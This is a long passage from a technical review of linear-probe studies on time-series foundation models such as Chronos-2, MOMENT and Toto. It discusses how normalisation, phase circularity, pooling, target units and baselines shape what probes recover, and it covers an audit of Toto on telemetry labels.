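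Other components in the signal preserve some information about amplitude. If a signal consists of a sine and some noise, doubling both leaves the standardised input unchanged, but doubling only the sine changes it. The input to the network therefore still contains information about the sine's size relative to the rest of the signal. This may be why the typical system has an R² of about 0.35, rather than 0, for sine amplitude in three-component mixtures.

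Changes within the window also survive, because standardising subtracts one mean from the whole window. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, fitted linear probes to three models, including Chronos-2 and MOMENT. The probes classified windows of 128 samples as steady, shifting in mean halfway, changing in variance halfway or trending throughout. For all three models, the probes separated the four classes well when the changes were strong. In Aionoscope, likewise, the typical R² is 0.579 for the size of a level change but −0.003 for a sine's constant offset.

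Some models keep the scale in another way, including those that did best on Aionoscope's parameters. MantisV2 standardises the series, but it also splits the raw series into 32 patches and encodes the mean and standard deviation of each (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *MantisV2*). The original Mantis does the same. *NuTime* (2023) describes a model that normalises short windows one at a time and embeds each window's mean and standard deviation. MantisV2 had a mean R² of 0.689, the original Mantis 0.625 and NuTime 0.597, compared with 0.365 for Chronos-2. This fits the lopsided spread for amplitude but does not prove that the scale statistics are the cause, because, as Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero point out, the high-scoring systems are related and also share features of their design and training. Isolating the cause would require training the same model with and without the scale statistics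 and probing both.

Keeping the scale can lower classification accuracy. *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) compared encoders trained on raw and normalised inputs, and concluded that the raw version encodes mostly amplitude, as a shortcut. Normalising raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on a collection of single-channel datasets and lowered it by 1.5 points on a multichannel one. A designer who decides whether to normalise based on classification also determines, perhaps unintentionally, which parameters a later probe can find.

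Standardisation does not explain every result in the table. It would remove the amplitude of a lone logarithmic trend just as it removes that of a lone sine, yet the typical R² for the trend's amplitude is 0.891. Perhaps the trend is often large enough to dominate the mixture, so its relative size indicates its absolute size. Checking the parameter ranges would help settle this.

Offset, by contrast, has surprisingly low scores, and even the best system reaches an R² of only 0.087 for a sine. This is partly because, when three components each have an offset, only the sum of the offsets affects the signal, so the data can't show how it divides among them. If the offsets are independent and have equal variance, the sum explains a third of the variance of each, so a probe with perfect access to the sum would have an R² of 0.33. The best score for the intercept of a linear trend, 0.326, is close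 to that. The best scores for the offsets of the three waves are much lower, at 0.049 to 0.090, which could mean that these offsets vary less than whatever else moves the signal's average.

### Why a probe for a raw angle falls short

Standardisation cannot explain the results for phase, because it leaves phase unchanged. But phase is an angle, so 359 degrees is next to 0 degrees. If phase is encoded as a single number, the target jumps from one end of its range to the other where the signal barely changes.

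Suppose that a network encodes phase perfectly as a circle, with one unit equal to sin φ and another to cos φ, and nothing else that depends on φ. Let φ be equally likely to take any value from −π to π. The best linear probe for φ then follows from a few averages:

- The variance of φ is (2π)²/12, or π²/3.
- The covariance of φ with cos φ is 0, because positive and negative angles cancel, so the cosine is no help.
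- The covariance of φ with sin φ is the average of φ·sin φ, which is 1.
- The variance of sin φ is ½, so the best weight is 1 divided by ½, and the probe predicts 2·sin φ.

The variance that this probe explains is the squared covariance divided by the variance of sin φ, which is 2. Therefore

R² = 2 / (π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

The errors are worst near the jump. The probe predicts 2.00 at 90 degrees (1.57 radians), which is fairly close, but 0.03 at 179 degrees (3.12 radians). Moving the jump, for example by measuring the angle from 0 to 2π, changes the weights but not the R². The same effect limits R² to 0.66 for days of the week, which are seven points on the circle.

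The 0.61 limit applies only to some representations of phase. If the network also had a unit equal to sin 2φ, the probe could reach 0.76, and a similar unit for each further multiple of the angle would bring it closer to 1. These extra units help the probe imitate the jump, but a network has no obvious reason to learn them for a quantity that has no jump.

The remedy, as with the days of the week, is to train the probe to predict the sine and cosine of the angle. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), which analyses transformers that learn in context from experience, does this with its linear probes for angles and uses the arctangent function to turn the two predictions back into an angle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) likewise uses separate sine and cosine directions to read cyclic quantities, such as months and hours, from the language model Llama.

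In *Aionoscope Manifold Reconstruction Benchmark*, a draft proposal for extending the benchmark, Chemeris accepts that a linear probe can miss a circular variable. The draft proposes varying one parameter at a time and examining the shape the activations trace. Sweeping frequency should normally give an ordered curve, and sweeping phase should give a closed loop. The draft argues that a nonlinear probe alone would not be enough, because it might recover phase from a representation too tangled to be useful for anything else.

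Even so, the circularity of phase explains only part of the failure, and most of it must have another cause. A system that encoded phase as a perfect circle would score 0.61 if phase covered the full circle evenly, but the typical system scores 0.023 and the best scores 0.291.

### What averaging over time removes

One likely cause is the averaging step before the probe. A unit that follows the wave has activation sin(ωt + φ) at time t. Its value at any known time carries information about the phase φ, but its average over whole periods is 0 for every φ.

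Suppose a unit computes the squared difference between neighbouring samples. For a wave of amplitude 1 and frequency ω in radians per sample, the average of this output over whole periods is 2·sin²(ω/2), which rises with frequency up to the highest the sampling can represent and does not depend on phase. Averaging can therefore preserve frequency and erase phase even when every layer contains both.

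The general principle comes from research on image networks. An operation is shift-equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output in the same way, as convolution does. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) explains that summing the output removes its dependence on the shift, because a sum ignores order. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes this loss of shift information in terms of frequencies, since averaging a signal keeps only its component at frequency zero. The principle applies to phase because changing a sine wave's phase shifts it in time.

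Real time-series models are not exactly shift-equivariant. They cut the input into patches, and many add information about position, so some units may follow the wave only near the start of the window. The average of such a unit does depend on phase. Scores above zero are therefore possible, such as the best system's 0.291, but how much phase information remains after averaging will differ from model to model.

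The probe should do poorly on the times of events for the same reason, and its scores for them are low. A level change is a partial exception, because the average activation of a unit that is active only after the change depends on how much of the window remains. That may be why the typical R² is higher for the time of a level change (0.297) than for the time of a spike (0.161), although the interquartile ranges across systems overlap.

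Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, explain the effect of averaging differently, by deriving bounds on how far a transformer's output can move when its input changes slightly. With n positions in the sequence, the bound shrinks as 1/√n for averaging and grows as √n for summing, which they take as a reason to average for global properties and sum for local ones. This difference cannot explain the phase result, because an average is a sum divided by n, and a linear probe can undo the division by using larger weights. The probe cannot recover the order of the positions, which both averaging and summing discard.

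Testing how much the averaging matters doesn't require retraining a network. One could fit probes for the sine and cosine of phase to the activations at single positions and compare them with probes fitted to the average. This would separate the effect of the averaging from that of the circular target. If phase were still unreadable in single-component signals with both changes in place, the network itself would be the most likely cause.

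### What a low score leaves open

Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero present the benchmark as a source of hypotheses rather than a ranking of architectures. They give successes more weight than failures, because a probe on single positions, a nonlinear probe or fine-tuning might still succeed where a linear probe on averaged activations fails.

In their own baselines, a linear probe on simple statistics of the signal had a mean R² between 0.27 and 0.53, depending on the signal's length. When they combined the statistics with spectral features, the mean R² fell to between −67 and −7. Adding features cannot remove information, so the drop must come from how the probe fits them. The drop also shows a weakness of averaging R² over many targets. R² has no lower limit, so a few very low scores can dominate the mean.

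The range of the statistics baseline includes the mean R² of Chronos-2 (0.365) and TiConvNext (0.419), so a probe on either of these large models may recover the parameters no better overall than a probe on simple statistics.

The signals also limit the conclusions because they are synthetic, have one channel and are built from a small set of components, so a probe may succeed through shortcuts that would not exist in real data. Many of the models were trained on series sampled much more slowly than these signals' 500 samples per second, and each model receives signals of the length it was built for. Differences between systems may therefore reflect sampling rate and signal length as much as what the models learned. Comparing parameters within one system avoids the differences in length, but some parameters still show up more clearly in the signal than others.

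## Why studies of the same property disagree

Probing results can differ between studies even when the target is the same, so if a probe reads frequency well in one study and a probe for a new target fails in another, the change of target is only one possible reason. Several groups have probed time-series models for frequency or the related property of periodicity, and their conclusions range from near-perfect recovery to frequency being among the hardest properties to read. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group had the probe predict and how it scored the predictions.

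### Telling a wave from a flat line

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for the layers where a network separates periodic series from others. They mapped MOMENT-Large, a 24-layer model that cuts a series of 512 samples into 64 patches. Their synthetic series were flat lines, straight trends and sine waves with or without a trend. At each layer they trained a linear probe on every patch, and another on the average over patches, to tell two classes apart. They then measured how far apart the classes lay:

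separation = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations in each class. Separating sine waves from flat lines required the whole series, while the first and last patches were enough to separate rising from falling trends. The study found no specific location for amplitude, perhaps because MOMENT normalises its input.

These results have no absolute scale, because Wiliński and colleagues rescaled the separations to run from 0 to 1. Raw values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three layers become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do raw values of 20, 50 and 80. The maps show where separation peaks, but not whether it is greater for one model or property than for another.

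The target is also much narrower than frequency. The paper's appendix lists settings in which every sine wave has a period of 128 samples, an amplitude of 50 and no noise. The waves without a trend differ only in level, which MOMENT removes before its first layer. These waves therefore all become the same input, and all flat lines become a series of zeros, so the probe only has to tell two inputs apart. One figure caption mentions waves of varying frequency, so some runs may have used other settings.

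Normalisation may also explain the result for trends. It turns every noiseless rising line, whatever its slope, into the same line from −1.73 to 1.73, and every noiseless falling line into the mirror image of that line. The two differ most at the ends, where Wiliński and colleagues found the separation.

They also tried to make a model's output periodic. While the model processed a flat line, they added the difference between the median activations for waves and for flat lines at every layer and patch. The outputs of both MOMENT and Chronos became periodic. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EIDOS*, tried something similar on their own forecasting model, EIDOS, and on the newer Chronos-2 and Moirai 2. EIDOS produced waves, but the other two barely responded. The Chronos results may differ because Zhou and colleagues used a different version of the model or because they changed only its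 last layer.

### Recovering the parameters of seven kinds of series

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, set their probes a harder task, predicting the numbers that generated each series. They used seven kinds of series:

- autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise
- random walks with drift
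- straight trends with noise
- sudden shifts in level
- sudden shifts in variance
- sums of one or more sine waves with noise, which they call spectral
- time-warped sine waves, whose time axis is unevenly stretched

They pooled the activations at each layer of Chronos and MOMENT into one vector per series, trained a linear probe on 80% of the series, and measured its mean squared error on the rest. Errors were lower for the autoregressive coefficient, the slope of a trend and the level shift, and higher for the spectral and time-warped series. For most properties, the error was close to its lowest by the second layer, but for variance shifts it kept falling with depth. Errors were lower for Chronos than for MOMENT on all seven properties. The paper plots the errors by layer but gives no table of values.

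Pandey and colleagues also applied the trained probes unchanged to series that combined two of the seven kinds, and performance fell. A probe that predicts the parameters of one kind of series in isolation may therefore need refitting when that series is combined with another.

*MOMENT* reports that the model captures frequency, based on plots of the main directions of variation for single sine waves, with no probe score. This can be compatible with the poor spectral result, because a network can arrange single waves neatly by frequency even if a linear probe performs poorly on sums of several waves.

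### How units can reverse a ranking

Because mean squared error depends on units, it can even rank two targets in the opposite order to R². The typical Aionoscope scores for sine amplitude and frequency provide a realistic example. Amplitudes run from 0.2 to 1.2. For a model with a window of 512 samples, frequencies run from about 1 to 225 Hz. If both are uniformly distributed, their variances are 1²/12, or 0.083, and 224²/12, or about 4,180. The mean squared error is (1 − R²) times the variance:

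| Target | R² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 0.349 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| Frequency in hertz | 0.907 | 4,180 | 389 |
| Frequency in cycles per sample | 0.907 | 0.0167 | 0.0016 |

When frequency is measured in hertz, its error is thousands of times larger than amplitude's, although the probe explains far more of the variance in frequency. Dividing every frequency by the sampling rate of 500 Hz converts it to cycles per sample and makes its error smaller than amplitude's, without changing the network or the quality of the predictions.

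Units can also affect how well a probe fits. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, gives the same R² in any units, because multiplying the target by a constant multiplies every prediction by the same constant. A probe trained for a fixed number of small steps may give a different R², because a target with large values may need weights that are too large to reach in that many steps. Chemeris and colleagues trained their probes for 1,250 steps on raw target values, so even their R² scores may depend somewhat on units.

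### Did Pandey and colleagues normalise their targets?

Pandey and colleagues describe no normalisation of the targets. They standardise the input series for four of the seven kinds, including the spectral and time-warped ones, but this does not put the parameters on a common scale. Their error formula sums the squared errors of the raw parameters.

This problem doesn't affect comparisons within one kind of series, because the units stay the same. We can therefore conclude from the errors that Chronos beats MOMENT on spectral series, or that variance shifts become easier to read with depth, but not that spectral parameters are harder to read than a slope or an autoregressive coefficient.

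We can't tell which way the units bias the ranking without knowing exactly what the spectral probe predicts. If it predicts only frequency in cycles per sample, the values lie between 0 and 0.5. With a uniform distribution, a probe that always guesses the mean would then have a mean squared error of just 0.021. An autoregressive coefficient spread uniformly from −1 to 1 has a variance of 0.333, so its probe would need an R² above 0.94 to achieve a lower error. In that case, the units would make frequency look easy, and a poor result for it would be more striking. But if the target also includes the phases of the waves, each phase has a variance of 3.29, and failing to read phase could hide an excellent result for frequency.

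Sums of waves raise another problem, because swapping the first and second waves leaves the signal unchanged, so nothing in it indicates which frequency is labeled first. If the *k* frequencies are independent and in random order, the best prediction for each is their average, which explains only 1/*k* of the variance. With two waves, a probe that reads both frequencies perfectly would therefore have an R² of 0.5. Sorting the frequencies before fitting would solve this, but Pandey and colleagues do not mention doing so.

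They also cite two-dimensional plots of the activations, in which spectral series look fragmented and tangled. This evidence doesn't depend on units, but a plot coloured by one frequency will look disordered if the other frequencies vary too, even when the network represents every frequency well.

### The frequency studies side by side

*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) helps narrow down the causes. The researchers probed networks trained on many small synthetic datasets to predict missing values in a new dataset from its known points. Several of these networks are general models for tabular data, and none is a dedicated time-series forecaster. The table gives frequencies in cycles per sample because hertz would not be comparable across studies.

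| Study | Target | Frequency range | Noise | Pooling | Model | Probe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiliński and colleagues | Class: sine wave or flat line | 0.008 only | None | Single patches, and their average | MOMENT-Large | Linear, trained to separate classes | Separation, rescaled to 0–1 |
| Pagani and colleagues | Band: below or above a boundary | 0.004 to 0.49 | None | None, one decoder state | Chronos-Bolt (Tiny) | Linear | Space saving near 1 in decoder blocks |
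| Pandey and colleagues | Continuous: parameters of summed waves | Within 0 to 0.5 | Gaussian | One vector per series | Chronos, MOMENT | Linear | Mean squared error, among the highest of seven |
| Chemeris and colleagues | Continuous: frequency of one wave | One cycle per window to 0.45 | Two other components, sometimes noise | Average | 37 systems | Linear | Median R² 0.907 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Continuous: frequency of one wave | 0.004 to 0.04 | None | Average | Six networks | Ridge | R² 0.967 to 1.000 |

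The near-perfect band results and the R² of 0.907 are compatible. Pagani and colleagues used seven boundaries, which divide the range into eight bands. If the bands are equally wide and the frequencies are uniformly distributed, knowing the right band and guessing its midpoint gives an R² of 1 − 1/64, or 0.984. Knowing only which half of the range a frequency is in gives 0.75, and knowing only that a wave is present, as in the study by Wiliński and colleagues, gives 0.

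Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use another kind of score in *Dynamical Parameters*. They fitted ridge probes to nine forecasting models for properties including oscillation frequency. They divide the correlation between predicted and true values by the correlation that an observer who knows the signal's form and its other parameters would achieve. If the probe's correlation is 0.76 and the observer's is 0.80, the score is 0.95, even though the probe's R² is at most 0.76², or 0.58. The division allows for noisy data, but a score of 0.95 here is therefore not equivalent to an R² of 0.95 elsewhere.

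### Which causes the evidence can separate

Comparisons within a single study are the best evidence about why results differ, because most of the set-up stays fixed. Sharma and colleagues compared a trained network, DVA-PFN, with a copy that had random weights. A linear probe for frequency had an R² of 0.998 on the trained network and 0.18 on the untrained one, so training made frequency linearly recoverable. A larger, nonlinear probe reached at least 0.99 on both, so a study using only that probe would have shown almost no effect of training.

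Probes predicted the frequency of sine waves with an average R² of 0.951 in five small networks that had never trained on waves. Their training data came only from decision trees, which produce step-shaped functions. The same networks averaged 0.089 with random weights.

Adding parameters to the target had a large effect. In DVA-PFN, a linear probe had an R² of 0.98 for one frequency, 0.96 for two, and 0.50 for two frequencies and two amplitudes together. The drop to 0.50 may come entirely from the amplitudes, because averaging two scores of 0.96 with two scores of 0 gives 0.48. In TabPFN, one of the models for tables, Sharma and colleagues found that they could read the frequencies but not the amplitudes. The spectral score in the study by Pandey and colleagues could hide a similar split.

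Pooling mattered much less. Sharma and colleagues replaced the plain average over positions in DVA-PFN with a learned weighted average, using a nonlinear probe for both. R² rose from 0.999 to 1.000 for one parameter and from 0.560 to 0.610 for four. So averaging probably doesn't explain a poor result for the frequency of a single wave, at least in this network, although it can destroy information about phase.

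The effect of signal length is less certain. For TabPFN, R² was 0.993 with 250 points per signal and 0.889 with 120. The shorter signals may explain the lower score, but the two figures come from separate analyses, and Sharma and colleagues compare scores only within each analysis.

The choice of model also matters, but its effect on frequency scores is moderate when every model is tested under the same protocol. In Aionoscope, frequency scores for the middle half of systems span about 0.1. The gap between typical frequency and phase scores is much larger, so differences between systems cannot explain it.

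No such yardstick exists for the gap between the results of Pandey and colleagues and those of Chemeris and colleagues. The two studies differ in models, signals, targets and scores, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Pandey and colleagues' plots for MOMENT stop at layer 12, so they may have used the smaller Base version rather than the 24-layer one that Wiliński and colleagues mapped. They could narrow the possibilities without new models by reporting R² separately for each parameter, first on single waves and then on sums with the frequencies sorted. If frequency scored well on single waves, that would rule out the models as the explanation.

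## Telemetry labels: when the raw input does as well as the model

A researcher can often calculate how much an artificial signal reveals about a target, but with real measurements the practical way to find out is to train other models, as baselines, on the same input and see how well they predict the target. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, did this for four targets in one forecasting model. The probe beat every baseline on two targets, tied with the best baseline on the third and did much worse on the fourth.

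### The audit of Toto

Datadog built the model, Toto, to forecast telemetry, the measurements that computer systems record about themselves, such as memory use and error rates. Mavani and colleagues audited the first open version, which has 151 million parameters. Datadog has since replaced it, and according to *Toto 2.0* (2026), even a 22-million-parameter version of the successor forecasts telemetry better than the original.

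The data come from BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 telemetry series that Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) introduced in *This Time is Different*, together with Toto itself. A series can have many variates, which are parallel measurements returned by one database query, such as the failed requests of each service. The audit probes for four labels:

- cadence, meaning whether the interval between measurements falls in the short or the medium group
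- metric type, which is a gauge (the latest reading), a rate (events per second) or a distribution (a summary over several sources, such as an average)
- domain, which is application usage, infrastructure or database
- number of variates, grouped as 1, 2 to 8, 9 to 32, or more than 32

These labels differ in how closely they are tied to the numbers in the series. The number of variates is the width of the input. For the domain, Cohen and colleagues had a language model classify the text of the query and people check the classifications. They removed such text from Toto's training data, and the numbers alone may not reveal the domain.

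Mavani and colleagues cut windows of 1,024 observations, which excluded 489 series that were too short. They split the remaining series at random five times, each time into 500 for training, 421 for validation and 422 for testing. All windows from one series went to the same set, so a probe could not score well by recognising a series from training. The frequency study on Chronos-Bolt split by window, which left that possibility open. Because the five test sets overlap, the variation in scores between them shows how much the scores depend on the split, not how they would change on another company's systems.

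Mavani and colleagues treat any overlap between BOOM and Toto's training data as unknown. Cohen and colleagues report that the training data came from production systems and that BOOM came from a separate staging environment. That should rule out shared series, though series from the two environments may still look alike.

The probe is a logistic regression on activations from one of 13 layers, averaged over variates. Validation scores decide which layer and which positions in the window it reads. The audit compares it with five kinds of baseline:

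- a linear probe on six statistics of the last 64 observations, such as their mean and standard deviation
- four models trained from scratch on the raw window: a convolutional network, a Fourier neural operator (a network that works on frequency components), a small transformer, and gradient-boosted decision trees that receive 15 computed features
- the same probe on Toto with random weights
- the same probe on Toto with its 12 trained blocks in a shuffled order
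- a probe on the intact Toto with shuffled training labels, which shows the score to expect by chance

### The four labels side by side

The scores are macro-F1 on the test series, averaged over the five splits. For each label, the raw-window column gives the score of whichever of the four models did best on validation data.

| Label | Toto | Best raw-window model | Six statistics | Random weights | Shuffled blocks | Shuffled labels |
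|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.409 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.486 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.347 | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.321 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.394 | 0.317 |
| Number of variates | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.635 | 0.250 | 0.428 | 0.217 |

Toto leads the best raw-window model by 0.133 on cadence (95% half-width 0.063 across splits) and by 0.047 on metric type (half-width 0.036). Both leads are positive in all five splits, and Toto also beats random weights and shuffled blocks on both labels every time. These results support the claim that Toto's trained layers make cadence and metric type easier to read than they were from the raw window with any of the models tried.

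A window always holds 1,024 observations, so it covers less than three hours at one measurement every ten seconds, but three and a half days at one every five minutes. Daily cycles therefore show up only in the slower series. Mavani and colleagues suggest that regularities over time may explain the cadence result, but leave testing this to later work. If they are right, cadence is closely related to frequency, which probes recover well from artificial signals. That would also help explain why the strongest raw-window model for cadence uses frequency components.

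For domain, the results support only the weaker claim that training made the label more readable. The trained network scores 0.484 and the one with random weights 0.362. But decision trees with 15 features do just as well without Toto, and their accuracy is higher in every split (0.573 against 0.534 on average). Someone who saw only the probe score and the random-weights baseline would wrongly conclude that Toto has learned something about domains that is not readily available in the input.

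The number of variates is a more extreme case of the same problem. The Fourier neural operator scores 0.961 on this label from the raw window. Toto's lead over random weights is 0.221, slightly more than its lead for cadence (0.219), so this would be Toto's best label if random weights were the only baseline.

The comparison favors the three neural raw-window models because their input nearly gives them the number of variates. Each variate has its own channel, empty channels are filled with zeros, and an extra channel gives the share of channels that hold real variates. The six statistics and the decision trees have no such channels and still beat Toto, at 0.635 and 0.663. One of the six statistics is the spread between the variates' averages, which is zero when there is only one variate, so it is almost enough on its own to identify the single-variate group.

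Toto's probe reads an average over variates, and an average does not show whether it was taken over 5 vectors or 50. The first 11 of Toto's 12 blocks process each variate separately, and only the last one mixes them. Validation picked the last layer for this label in every split, as one would expect if the count becomes available only there. Mavani and colleagues consider averaging one of several possible causes. Summing over variates instead would be a simple test, because a sum can carry information about how many variates a series has.

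### A linear probe against nonlinear rivals

Toto computes its activations from the window, so they cannot contain more information about cadence than the window does. If the probe scores higher than the raw-window models, those models failed to extract information that was there. They had 500 training series and at most about 247,000 parameters, while Toto had already trained on more than two trillion data points. The probe's lead on metric type looks especially fragile. It beats the best raw-window model by 0.047, much less than the spread among the four raw-window models, which range from 0.366 to 0.498, so a somewhat better raw-window model might close the gap.

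The comparison also puts Toto at a disadvantage, because the raw-window models are nonlinear and the probe is linear. A tie on domain could therefore mean that Toto encodes the information in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

Training the same learner separately on the activations and the raw input removes part of this ambiguity. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) probed six frozen forecasting models on five datasets of sparse series, such as store sales and taxi pickups, to predict which of the next 64 positions would contain any activity. They trained one logistic regression on the activations and another on the raw window, and added gradient-boosted trees on the raw window as a stronger baseline. The probe beat raw logistic regression in 22 of 30 model-dataset pairs. Against the trees, all six probes lost on web traffic, but three of the six won on M5,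 a retail sales dataset.

A raw-input baseline can be at a disadvantage even when it uses the same learner as the probe. On the taxi data, the probes led raw logistic regression by a median of 0.087, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The forecasting models rescale every window by its own statistics, but the raw regression used averages from the training year, and the test data came from another year. When Schoess and von Wangenheim fitted the raw regression on windows from the test year, its score rose by 0.086, almost the whole lead.

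Whether a probe beats the raw-input baseline can also depend on how difficult the target is. Choi and colleagues trained probes to tell steady windows from ones with a shift or trend, and ran the same test at several strengths of change. At full strength, logistic regression on summary statistics had a macro-F1 of 0.959, compared with 0.924 for the probe on Chronos-2. At a quarter of that strength, the baseline fell to 0.501 and the probe only to 0.680. Adding a few statistics about change over time, such as autocorrelation, raised the baseline to 0.617. Testing only strong shifts would therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the network adds nothing, while comparing it only with the simpler statistics on moderate shifts would overstate its contribution.

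### Labels that go together

If most rates come from applications and most gauges from infrastructure, a probe trained to predict metric type may partly be detecting domain. In BOOM, these two labels are moderately associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.40 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Cadence is nearly independent of both, with a V of about 0.05.

Mavani and colleagues therefore repeated the probes with the other two labels held fixed. Among infrastructure gauges, the cadence probe still scored 0.697, against 0.586 for random weights. Among short-cadence application series, the metric type probe scored 0.502, against 0.395. Both leads held in all five splits. The domain results were less consistent. Among short-cadence gauges, the domain probe scored 0.406, against 0.350 for random weights and 0.376 for the six statistics, but its lead over random weights disappeared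 in one of the five splits and its lead over the statistics in two.

This check is useful but narrow. Each class had only 11 to 26 test series, and Mavani and colleagues did not retrain the raw-window models on these subsets, so we don't know whether the lead over the strongest rivals holds there. The six statistics are a poor substitute for those models, at least for cadence, where they score below the shuffled labels even on the full data.

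A harsher test in the paper's appendix casts some doubt on the metric-type result. When the test series came from a domain absent from training, the cadence probe still scored 0.654, but the metric-type probe fell from 0.545 to 0.281, compared with 0.220 for random weights. The mix of metric types differs between domains, which can lower macro-F1 on its own, but the drop still suggests that the probe depends partly on how each type of metric looks in a familiar domain. The check with fixed labels would not reveal this because it stayed within one domain.

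### A partial repetition in MOMENT

The audit repeated the four probes on MOMENT-base, using the same splits of the series but windows of 512 observations.

| Label | MOMENT | Random weights | Six statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.632 | 0.556 | 0.401 |
| Metric type | 0.499 | 0.452 | 0.351 |
| Domain | 0.437 | 0.409 | 0.337 |
| Number of variates | 0.259 | 0.257 | 0.668 |

The first three labels beat both baselines in every split, and the number of variates fails again. MOMENT's leads over random weights are much smaller than Toto's, and there were no raw-window models for MOMENT. Those from the Toto experiment allow a rough comparison, although they saw twice as much of each series. They scored 0.633 on cadence, 0.498 on metric type and 0.482 on domain, so MOMENT would have tied on two labels and lost on the other. The repetition confirms that training makes these labels more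 readable, but not the stronger finding that cadence and metric type are easier to read from the model than from the raw input.

### Moving the reading without moving the forecast

To test whether Toto uses the information a probe reads, Mavani and colleagues used another target, the burstiness of the next 64 observations. Burstiness is the largest deviation from the window's median, divided by the series' typical deviation. They chose it because it gives a directional prediction. If Toto uses this information, a higher probe reading should lead to a burstier forecast.

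They took 40 windows per split that were followed by calm and paired each with two donor windows from other series, one followed by a burst and one picked at random. At the last layer, they replaced the calm window's activations h with a blend, (1 − β)h + βd, where d is the donor's activations and β is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The bursty donor gave a higher probe reading than the random donor for 65.5% of windows. It gave a burstier forecast for only 48%, 43% and 39% of windows at β = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the forecasts did not follow the reading.

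This is only weak evidence that Toto does not use burstiness, because the intervention was weak. With a linear probe, the 65.5% depends only on the probe's readings for the two donors, and in about a third of cases the supposedly bursty donor had the lower reading. This is not surprising, since the probe's R² is 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the six statistics. The forecast measure may also miss real effects, because it uses the median of 16 sampled forecasts, which can stay flat even if the model's predicted probability of a spike is 40%. The random donors were also not matched to the bursty ones, so the two may differ in other ways. A version on MOMENT that used matched donors and measured forecast error had a similar outcome.

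The two labels with the best claim to reflect something in the model, cadence and metric type, had no such test.

### The same probe on outside data

The audit also includes a case where the probing method was applied unchanged to a new target, coordination, which measures how far the variates of a series move together. A variate is active if its average over the next 64 observations differs from its average over the last 64 by more than half its typical deviation. Coordination is the share of active variates that move up or the share that move down, whichever is larger, and it is zero if no variate is active. If 6 of 10 variates move up, 1 moves down and 3 are inactive, coordination is 6/7, or 0.86.

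Mavani and colleagues trained the probe on BOOM and then applied it, with its weights and scaling fixed, to Toto's activations on outside data such as electricity prices, retail sales and weather. Average R² was −0.94 over 11 datasets from one collection and −17.7 over four from another. An R² of −17.7 means the squared error was almost 19 times that of always guessing the mean.

A constant offset can produce such a figure even when the probe's predictions still track the true values. Suppose coordination in the new data has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the predictions are perfect except that each is 0.43 too high. The squared error is then 0.43², or 0.185, against a variance of 0.01, so R² is −17.5. Reporting the correlation between predictions and true values alongside R² would show whether they still move together. Mavani and colleagues point out that only refitting the probe on the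 new series could show whether Toto's activations there contain information about coordination.

### How well untrained encoders do

The random-weights baseline did badly on cadence in Toto but almost matched the trained network on domain in MOMENT. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) measured how often such near-ties occur. They took seven pretrained models from four families and made five copies of each with random weights. They classified series from a public archive of 30 multichannel datasets, using frozen activations and four classifiers, two linear and two nonlinear. Some combinations needed too much compute or failed to run, leaving 183 model-dataset pairs. The table gives accuracy averaged over classifiers and datasets.

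| Model | Random weights | Pretrained | Gain (points) | Datasets where pretraining won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | 0.680 | 0.703 | 2.29 | 21 of 26 |
| MOMENT-Base | 0.684 | 0.698 | 1.43 | 17 of 26 |
| MOMENT-Large | 0.684 | 0.702 | 1.76 | 16 of 26 |
| Mantis | 0.702 | 0.728 | 2.56 | 18 of 26 |
| MantisV2 | 0.695 | 0.721 | 2.58 | 16 of 26 |
| UniTS | 0.628 | 0.651 | 2.24 | 18 of 27 |
| NuTime | 0.574 | 0.626 | 5.19 | 21 of 26 |

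The average gain from pretraining is 2.58 percentage points. The untrained copies did better in 53 of the 183 pairs, and the gain was at most 2 points in half of all pairs. Only NuTime's advantage remains statistically significant after correction for seven tests. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim stress that the other models may still have gained modestly, because 26 datasets are too few to rule that out. The average gain is 2.3 points with linear classifiers and 2.8 with nonlinear ones, so the choice of a linear classifier does not hide a large benefit.

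When the target changes, the spread in pretraining's effect across datasets matters more than the average effect. Pretraining raised MOMENT-Small's accuracy by 21.5 points on the EigenWorms dataset and lowered it by 21.8 points on HandMovementDirection, so a model's gain on one target does not reliably predict its gain on the next. Results also varied by model in the study by Schoess and von Wangenheim, where pretrained activations beat random ones in 26 of 30 comparisons and all four exceptions came from one model, Timer.

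*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why untrained networks can score so well. A random network computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth target. In the paper's simulation, the targets were two hidden coordinates that generated the input. A linear probe on an untrained network reached an R² close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. Toto's layers are much wider, at 768 units.

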